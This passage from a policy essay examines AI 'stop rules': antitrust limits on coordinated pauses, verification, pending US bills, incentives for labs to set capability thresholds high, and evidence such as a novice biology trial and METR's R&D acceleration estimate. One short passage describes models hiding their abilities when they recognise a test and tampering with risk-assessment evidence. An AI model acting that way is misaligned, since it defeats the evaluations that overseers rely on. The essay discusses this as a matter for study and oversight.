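The supporters of a ban and the two companies disagree mainly about who has to prove what. The prohibition would keep work illegal until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, while the companies' proposals would let work continue until a model reaches a threshold. Safety under the companies' proposals therefore depends largely on whether a model reaches the threshold before it becomes dangerous. The prohibition would also stop developers from deciding for themselves when to resume. But it does not specify how to measure "broad"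 or "strong", so a government that wanted to end the ban could claim that both conditions had been met.

### Whether competitors may agree to stop

The companies could try to agree on a pause without waiting for a law or treaty. The most developed plan is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, which Felstead describes. If Larch fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and look for mitigations, and the labs resume work once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

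AI companies that agreed with each other to pause development might be breaking US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn some kinds outright, without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause would take the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

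According to Felstead, an antitrust specialist at the Center for Law & AI Risk, the legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. If each lab decides on its own to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but no lab can be sure the others will follow. If the labs sign a formal agreement, courts could well condemn it outright. A middle option is for each lab to contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

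Even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the potential victims are not the companies' customers. But companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

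New federal guidance on when competitors may work together would help, and two agencies have opened a public inquiry into the subject. A statute would help far more, because if Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The antitrust risk of a private agreement is a strong reason to prefer legislation. It also makes it hard for the labs to set up a pacing framework immediately, as the state lawmakers requested. But it does not excuse a company from stopping alone, which raises little antitrust concern.

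### Checking on those who agree, and on those who don't

An agreement also has to deter cheating. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $8 billion by secretly continuing to train while its rivals stopped, and would keep that gain even if caught. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $16 billion for cheating to lose money on average. With a 10% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $80 billion. A shared stop therefore needs either very good inspection or enormous penalties, and most of the proposals contain little about penalties.

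Training runs are harder to recognise than missile silos, which makes such an agreement harder to verify than the nuclear arms control it is often compared with. As EM360Tech points out, companies can use the same data centres, chips and cloud services for ordinary AI work and for frontier models. An inspector who sees a building full of chips can't tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training Larch's successor. Amodei's embedded evaluators would avoid much of this problem by working inside the companies, where they could see the training plans and talk to staff. This could work for the handful of American companies at the frontier, but it is much less likely to work in a country that does not let foreign evaluators in.

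Some critics expect that rivals would never join a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that one was "literally impossible", because even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Since then, Karpf notes, Musk and Altman have both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, and Parekh says the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and officials in Washington called it a hoax. Musk could praise the plan without slowing down, but the American companies no longer look like the main obstacle.

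China is a harder problem. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of it. If Chinese developers kept up their pace and each wait of 60 to 90 days shortened the lead by its full length, the lead would be gone after two to six waits. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips, which would slow China down without its consent, while seeking cooperation on safety. That may allow for short delays. A halt lasting years would need China's agreement, and so far the two governments have gone no further than a hotline for reporting incidents, which the White House announced in September.

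For anyone who wants to stop *only* by agreement, each of these obstacles is also a reason to continue for now. Expert opinion supports this position less than its defenders might expect. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The statement they agreed with was not conditional on other labs pausing too. The sample is small, and the experts did not have to bear the consequences of a pause. But many of them seem to have thought that a lab should stop when its own model is dangerous enough, whatever its rivals are doing.

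### Bills in Congress and an order in June

American law already makes some companies' published frameworks enforceable, but no federal statute yet requires a developer to stop at a capability threshold. Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to what Amodei wants. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety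 standards.

None of them is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, well after Amodei fears a catastrophic attack by AI agents. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American AI legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could push a bill through, though the White House may not welcome it. Bills that the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

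The government has shown that it can stop a model without a new statute. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users regained access on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) gives these dates. Nolan reports that officials then decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and that OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers.

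This stop was imposed from outside, and the developer could not end it by declaring its own safeguards adequate. In that respect it was stronger than anything in the companies' frameworks. But it restricted access to finished models, not training, and it applied to one company first while competitors kept selling their models. Nolan also describes the administration as restricting and releasing models "with few rules or transparency". A developer that does not know what triggered an order cannot prepare mitigations in advance or work out how to get the order lifted. A statute with published thresholds could give developers that information and apply to all of them on the same day.

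## How a stop rule can push thresholds toward extreme outcomes

Even when a law sets capability thresholds, someone has to decide where they go, and so far companies have mostly set their own. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold has a reason to set it at a level it doesn't expect its models to reach. It could more easily accept a lower threshold if it had promised only to add mitigations. If this argument is right, a stricter promise can mean that a model has to become more dangerous before the company must act.

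Williams and Freund describe a similar pressure at a later stage. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching one of the higher thresholds would have led to very costly mitigations or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. At that stage, a company's staff at least have test results to argue about, whereas when a company is tempted to set a threshold too high, there is no model to test yet and outsiders see only the final wording.

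### Where a developer would draw the line

Suppose a developer responds to a danger when

p × L ≥ c

where p is the chance of a catastrophe if it does nothing, L is the loss it counts, and c is the cost of responding. Let L be 1,000, in any unit. A halt that costs 200 is then worth its price once p reaches 20 per cent. Mitigations that cost 10 are worth theirs at 1 per cent.

To turn these figures into thresholds, the developer has to guess how dangerous each level of ability would be. When writing its framework, before it trains Larch, the imaginary biology model, it might guess that a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen would carry a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. A model that coaches them through most of the work would carry 8 per cent, and one that lets them do something they could never have done without it would carry 25 per cent. If the developer can only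 respond by halting, it will set its threshold at the 25 per cent level. If it can use mitigations, it will set the threshold at the 2 per cent level. It doesn't have to be cynical to choose the higher threshold, since the guesses and the loss are the same in both cases.

The result depends on how well the mitigations work. If they remove only a share r of the danger, they are worth using once p reaches c ÷ (r × L). Mitigations that remove half the danger are worth using from 2 per cent, but those that remove only a twentieth are not worth using until 20 per cent, the same threshold as for a halt. A developer that sets a low threshold but uses weak mitigations therefore gains little.

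The thresholds also depend on whose losses the developer counts. A company might count only a quarter of the loss, because most of the victims would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. It would then halt when the probability of catastrophe reached 80 per cent and mitigate at 4 per cent. If it counted a tenth, it would mitigate at 10 per cent but never halt, even if catastrophe were certain. Someone who counted everybody's losses would also require a greater danger to halt than to mitigate, and would be right to do so if the halt really cost society 200. The distortion arises because the company counts all of its own lost revenue but only part of other people's losses.

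The model also assumes that the developer expects to keep its promise. A strict rule earns goodwill immediately, while the cost comes later and only if the company obeys. Suppose a company promises to halt at a danger of 2 per cent. Obeying would mean paying 200 to avoid an average loss of 20, a net cost of 180. If the company thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that it would obey, the expected cost is 18, which is less than goodwill worth 30. So a low threshold doesn't prove good faith, and the pressure toward extreme thresholds is strongest on companies that intend to keep their promises.

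Most frameworks set out graduated responses that begin with mitigations and end with a halt. A halt is then worth its extra cost of 190 only if it removes enough of the danger that mitigations leave behind. If mitigations remove half the danger, the developer should halt at a probability of 38 per cent. If they remove 80 per cent of it, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and if they remove more than 81 per cent, the developer should never halt.

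With a ladder, the company therefore first responds earlier but halts later. This is fine if the mitigations remove 80 per cent of the danger, but if the company is wrong to believe they do, it will halt far too late.

### What the published thresholds require

Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks provide a check on the argument, because both reserve their strongest response for the top level. The table's last column gives an example of what a model could do without reaching each threshold, if the threshold is read literally.

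| Threshold | What a model has to do | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Meta 2025, Critical | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario, with a risk that Meta cannot mitigate in the proposed deployment | Greatly helping people who could have managed without it |
| Meta 2025, High | Give "significant uplift" towards a scenario | Giving modest help with key tasks |
| Meta 2026, Critical | Possibly "substantially contribute" to a scenario through further development, or "uniquely enable" one through deployment, with a risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Contributing substantially, but only once deployed |
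| Meta 2026, High | Possibly "substantially contribute" to a scenario once deployed | Making a minor contribution |
| OpenAI, High, biology | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Helping only experts with known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one from start to finish without people | Guiding thousands of novices to known pathogens |
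| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Making human hackers somewhat faster |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Without people, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Automating familiar attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
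| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Giving that much help to a few teams |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Tripling the pace of progress |

The top levels require far more than the levels below them, most clearly in the phrase "uniquely enable". Suppose six untrained people have a 1 in 100 chance of making a pathogen from textbooks and a 1 in 3 chance with Larch. Larch makes them more than thirty times as likely to succeed, but someone at Meta could still have argued in 2025 that it did not *uniquely* enable them, because they already had some chance without it. Larch would then have been rated High, which meant withholding the model but not stopping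 development. The condition could also become harder to meet as the industry advanced, because if two companies sold models that could do this, neither model would be unique.

Meta openly weighed the downside of false alarms. It wrote in 2025 that its approach avoided "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone", and that it wanted to avoid unduly hindering models that did not pose catastrophic risks. This is roughly the calculation in the model above, but a company could want to avoid false alarms at any threshold, including one that leads only to a filter.

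OpenAI's lower thresholds are less clear than they look. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level for biology doesn't say whether a model has to enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. For cybersecurity, the same commentary raises the concern that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI could therefore interpret these thresholds as fairly high ones without changing their wording.

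The gap between the High and Critical thresholds is largest for AI research. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks the High threshold is low enough, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. But he calls the Critical threshold, a superhuman scientist or a fivefold acceleration, "super high", and a model could go far past High before reaching it. Under OpenAI's 2023 definition, which he uses for comparison, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and checking a way to double the efficiency of training. The new threshold is well above that, and OpenAI raised it as its models were getting closer. The incentive argument predicts this, because stopping becomes a more realistic prospect as models approach the threshold.

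The speed test could also trigger very late. OpenAI gives the example of a generation of progress taking only four weeks. If that pace had to last three months before anyone declared a crossing, OpenAI would have built about three new generations by then. Mowshowitz expects at least four, since each new model could speed up work on the next. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and intends the superhuman scientist as the earlier sign, but a company that waited for either would have little warning.

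### Which harms count at all

A company decides which dangers need a threshold before it decides how high to set each one. Meta's 2025 framework covered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Two months later, OpenAI adopted a very similar list, based partly on Meta's, and added that the capability must be measurable.

An outcome is net new if nobody can currently bring it about, as described, with existing tools. The description can include the scale, the attacker and the cost. State laboratories can already produce many known pathogens, so that outcome is not net new, but six untrained people producing one for $50,000 probably is. The criterion makes sense, because a framework for AI should deal with what AI adds. But the result depends heavily on how the outcome is described. The framework can miss a harm that many people already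 cause, even if AI would make it ten times as common, unless the description includes that larger scale.

A baseline of "existing tools" can also move. If it includes last year's AI models, each release makes the next one's dangers less new, and the industry can move towards a catastrophe without any single step crossing the threshold. OpenAI avoided this in its criterion by excluding frontier AI and giving 2021 as an example of a baseline. Meta made a similar correction in 2026, and now asks what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". But for AI research, OpenAI measures its High threshold against 2024. Mowshowitz asks why it chose that year, since he thought in April 2025 that models were already very close to the threshold when measured against 2021.

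An outcome meets the other criterion if people feel its catastrophic effects immediately, or if the effects are inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to repair them. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals tonight meets the first condition. Meta says that some catastrophic harms will not meet the criterion, for example because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them, and that it deals with these through other processes. This is reasonable, because stopping a model in advance matters less when society has time to notice a harm and respond.

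This reasoning may fail for persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The 2025 version dropped the category because, OpenAI argued, many of the problems need society-wide solutions and the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz accepts the purpose of the irremediability test, but argues that persuasion could be impossible to undo in practice, because the people who would have to undo it would have been persuaded not to. This objection seems fair for a model at the old Critical level, but much weaker for one that writes good campaign adverts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise quite critical, supports dropping the category.

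Companies don't always apply the criterion strictly. Meta's 2026 list includes large-scale scams, which can build up over months and which banks can sometimes reverse. The criteria are also weak evidence for the incentive argument. They narrow the list both for thresholds that lead to a halt and for those that lead only to mitigations, so reluctance to halt can't be the whole explanation. Each item on the list also requires testing, which gives companies another reason to keep it short.

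### When the response changes

If developers set thresholds higher when the required response is more burdensome, they should lower them when the response becomes less so. Meta's 2026 revision looks like an example. It replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations" and also lowered part of the bar for the Critical level. A model now qualifies if its continued development "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas previously the model had to be one that "would uniquely enable" a scenario.

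Meta also reworded one of its cyberattack scenarios. The target changed from a fully patched network protected by the best available security practices in 2025 to one with security "typical for that class of environment" in 2026, which is usually much easier to break into. The new wording also requires the attack to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so the threshold is not lower in every respect. For dangers that arise from deployment, Meta kept the phrase "uniquely enable".

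This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Meta also had another year of experience with its framework, and it added loss of control to its list of risks, which needed thresholds that apply during development. The consequences of reaching the Critical level may not have become much less severe, because Meta still has to stop work on a Critical model until its safeguards are good enough. A change of label might have made a low threshold easier to accept inside Meta, but there is no public evidence of what its staff were thinking.

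Anthropic's revision two months earlier went partly the other way. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy had a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A higher threshold covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it also dropped the entry-level threshold and kept something like the higher one. The simplest version of the incentive argument predicts the opposite, since a company with less to fear from its thresholds should have kept the lower one. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid writing the affirmative case, and it still has some duties to delay at the remaining threshold. But if the incentive argument can explain both lower and higher thresholds in this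 way, it doesn't predict very much.

### Stop rules with thresholds within reach

Anthropic's early policy is the best counter-example, because it attached a pause to thresholds that were not extreme. The first important threshold concerned models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, a harm that Karnofsky does not put in the "maximal-stakes category". Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023 and activated the matching protections only twenty months later, in May 2025, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

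The higher thresholds were also within reach, since Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross them within two years. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people derived the original goals from abstract views about what would make the risk low, without asking whether a company could achieve them. He assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, and that they would "figure something out" if dangerous models came early and regulation did not. He also expected the policies to be easy to revise. In the model's terms, he did not think a company would ever bear the full cost of the halt.

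One critic who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic would ultimately pause only if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If so, crossing a threshold would not by itself force a pause, which would help explain why Anthropic could set its thresholds low.

The pressure came later, as Anthropic's systems approached the thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the systems lacked the relevant capabilities or that the company's mitigations were on track, though he doesn't think it made any unreasonable calls. His account helps his case for dropping the old rule, but it is also an awkward thing for an employee to admit, and nobody else has described the problem from the inside in as much detail. It supports the idea that an expensive response distorts a company's judgement, but it doesn't show that the expense affected where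 Anthropic first set its thresholds.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a different kind of counter-example, because it seemed remote but models improved fast enough to reach it soon. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the threshold "sounds extremely high". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the threshold. OpenAI confirmed the crossing on 1 September, less than seventeen months after publishing the threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

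OpenAI itself also declared that the threshold had been crossed, which would be surprising if it were determined never to admit a crossing. But a threshold can be too high even if a model reaches it, because much of the danger may lie below it. OpenAI may also have expected in 2025 to revise the threshold before any model reached it. And if writing down adequate safeguards is enough to end the halt, declaring a crossing is much less of a burden than the word "halt" suggests.

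Perhaps the simplest reply to the argument is that the worst outcomes deserve the strongest response, so the top thresholds naturally describe terrible things. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The same response would be excessive for a minor risk. Karnofsky thinks that very burdensome measures with little benefit provoke a backlash and encourage staff to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose.

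The reply is right about severity, but severity also affects how much proof a company should wait for. Suppose a new pathogen could cause a loss of 20,000 instead of 1,000. A halt costing 200 would then be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. A company that reserves its halt for the worst outcomes should therefore be ready to halt on fairly weak evidence that a model could cause one. A threshold can reasonably require an extreme outcome, but it should not also require near-certainty, as the wording "uniquely enable" nearly does.

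### Earlier warning levels

The obvious remedy is to add lower thresholds, so that a company can keep its halt for the worst dangers but has to do something useful before then. OpenAI describes its High level for AI research as an earlier milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at its Critical level. But the only specific requirement at High is a set of security controls, which doesn't guarantee much of that progress.

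What a company has to do at each level also matters, and Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic's goal of strong defences against jailbreaks turned out to be both. When the next target was protection against state-backed hackers, the urgency disappeared, because the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste effort and gradual improvements that would not meet the standard. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

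A warning level should also trigger preparations for the halt. Mowshowitz argues that pauses need to come before a model reaches the Critical level, because by then the dangerous model already exists. At the warning level, a developer could decide which training runs would stop, who would give the order, and what evidence would be enough. Without such a plan, intermediate levels could just make a company comfortable with each new step, since in the ladder model cheap mitigations are a reason to postpone the halt.

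Early thresholds also give governments more time to respond. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recalls the hope that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act. Legislators need months or years to act, and they would have very little time if a model crossed the threshold only when it could already cause a catastrophe.

### A short pause to investigate

Another remedy is to make stopping less burdensome. A company that would never agree to an open-ended halt at a 5 per cent risk might agree to stop for a few weeks to learn more about the risk.

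Suppose a developer thinks Larch carries a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and has no mitigations ready. The 5 per cent estimate combines a 1 in 10 chance that the true risk is 50 per cent with a 9 in 10 chance that it is zero. Carrying on has an expected loss of 50, and halting has a loss of 200. If a pause with a loss of 20 would reveal the true risk, the developer would lose the 20 and have a 1 in 10 chance of losing another 200 by halting, for an expected loss of 40. Pausing would then be the best of the three choices. If the pause had only an even chance of revealing the true risk, its expected loss would rise to 55, and the developer would do better to carry on.

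So a short pause helps if the company can learn what it needs to know in that time. Meta's 2025 framework included such a pause. The 2026 table of thresholds leaves it out, though development of a Critical model still has to wait until the risk assessments are complete. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 for a well-defined engineering job, and even so, some of the work stayed on hold afterwards.

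Questions about biology can take much longer to answer. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after Anthropic activated its stronger protections, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. A two-week pause would not have settled the question. A company can plan for this by saying in advance what happens if the investigation is inconclusive. If work resumes automatically, the pause mainly rewards slow investigation. If the pause continues automatically, it could become the expensive halt the company was trying to avoid, which would again give it a reason to set the threshold high.

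Anthropic has chosen to separate its findings about risk from its response to them. Karnofsky expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. He is probably right, but the remedy is drastic, because it removes the pressure on the company's judgement by removing most of the consequences of its findings.

### Thresholds that outsiders set

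Someone who would not bear the losses from a halt has less reason to set the threshold too high to be reached. On the earlier figures, a company that counts a quarter of the loss from a disaster would halt at 80 per cent, while a regulator that counts all of it would halt at 20 per cent. But regulators can also set the threshold too low. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delayed medicine might count only a tenth of the losses from halting, and set the threshold at 2 per cent. The public would then lose useful models for little benefit, though a regulator's threshold would apply to every company.

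Another risk is that regulators copy the companies' frameworks, which have already helped shape several laws. Karnofsky observes that, in the current political climate, it is much easier for governments to require what developers already do. If a company has set a threshold too high, a law based on its framework could repeat the error and give it more authority. Regulators would do better to start from their own estimate of the harm and ask companies for evidence about what their models can do.

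Even after a threshold is set, someone has to decide who applies it. Meta admitted in 2025 that evaluation science could not yet measure uplift definitively in numbers, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. If a regulator had written the words "significant uplift" into law, Meta's executives could still have decided what they meant. The outside assessors who now work inside OpenAI could also review the wording of its thresholds before the company trains its next models, when nobody yet knows which products a lower threshold would delay.

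## Whether anyone can tell that a threshold has been crossed

Stop rules and mitigation rules both require someone to notice when a model reaches a threshold. Developers usually begin with automated tests, such as exam questions on virology, and compare the results with scores they chose beforehand. If the results are worrying, they may commission slower studies, in which experts probe the model or volunteers try to do laboratory work with its help. Company officials then weigh the evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this for the company's leaders. At Anthropic, specialists draft an assessment and colleagues criticise it, but the current policy leaves "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

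Automated tests are better at showing that a model is harmless than that it is dangerous. If Larch, the imaginary biology model, cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses, it can hardly help a beginner grow them. If it answers every question, it may still not be much help, because the beginner also has to ask the right questions, spot wrong answers and learn to handle the equipment. The tests therefore become much less useful once models start passing them, and by February 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests.

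That leaves a lot to judgement, as Meta admitted in 2025 about uplift. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come near some thresholds, but staff could not tell whether the models had passed them. Slower studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

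Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies the decisive tests in advance. The company says it cannot yet give that much detail and asks for a strong overall argument instead. This is probably realistic, but an outsider reading one of the thresholds often cannot tell what result would count as crossing it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. A model that hid its abilities could cross a threshold without its developer noticing. Anthropic adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, so a deceptive model could also tamper with the evidence those assessments rely on.

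### Claude Opus 4 and "can't rule it out"

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's policy at the time required stronger protections even when it was unsure. Staff had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but they expected that a later model might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them early.

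When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections, but applied them anyway. It did rule out the need for the next level up. Explaining the standard in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

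Anthropic could act despite this much doubt because the protections imposed a fairly small burden. Classifiers screened users' messages and the model's answers for a narrow class of weapons-related content. They used only a moderate amount of extra computing power, though they would sometimes block a harmless question. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and staff might notice. If later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove the protections.

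Anthropic has kept the safeguards in place ever since. A "can't rule it out" standard takes effect roughly when the easy tests stop being informative, which may be well before a model has the ability that the threshold describes. This provides a welcome safety margin but is less useful for persuading anyone else, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. The standard also makes it somewhat less urgent to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, since the company has already applied the safeguards that a crossing would require. OpenAI used the same standard for Astra in August 2026, before it confirmed the crossing.

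### 153 novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps beginners is to give it to some beginners and see what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. They included the Opus 4 series, so the trial tested the kind of model that Anthropic had been unsure about a month earlier.

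The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

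Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), which is no sign of an effect (P = 0.759). The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without it. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a gap that is harder to explain by chance (P = 0.025). The people with AI also generally got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it completed the step. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

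Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that the models were below the threshold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the lower rates they got, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in a novice's odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6 per cent who succeeded without AI, this gives about 8.7 per cent, with a range of roughly 4.5 to 15.5 per cent. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Under that wording, someone could reasonably say that 15.5 per cent meets the threshold and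 8.7 per cent does not.

The trial may also have understated how useful AI can be, because participants had only four hours of training in using it and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to acquire any materials, as a real attacker would. Expert judgement was a poor substitute for the trial. Subject specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it.

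Anthropic had to choose its protections for Opus 4 in May 2025, before the trial began. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. A developer that waited for evidence of this quality would have had to hold its model back for most of a year and still would not have had a clear answer.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic and outsiders disagreed for months about the company's threshold for AI research, even though this threshold ought to be easier to check. One way to meet it is a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

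In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, and because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

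Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it did not show how close that guess was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

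METR published its own measurement on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

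The threshold of 2 is inside that interval, so the measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. The threshold's other conditions were less in doubt, since automation only has to be a plausible cause, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

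METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers cannot check it. Even people who saw all the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Without inside access, it would have been harder still to tell whether progress had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that it had not, apart from one jump. Only the scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable.

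Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher if overall progress has doubled:

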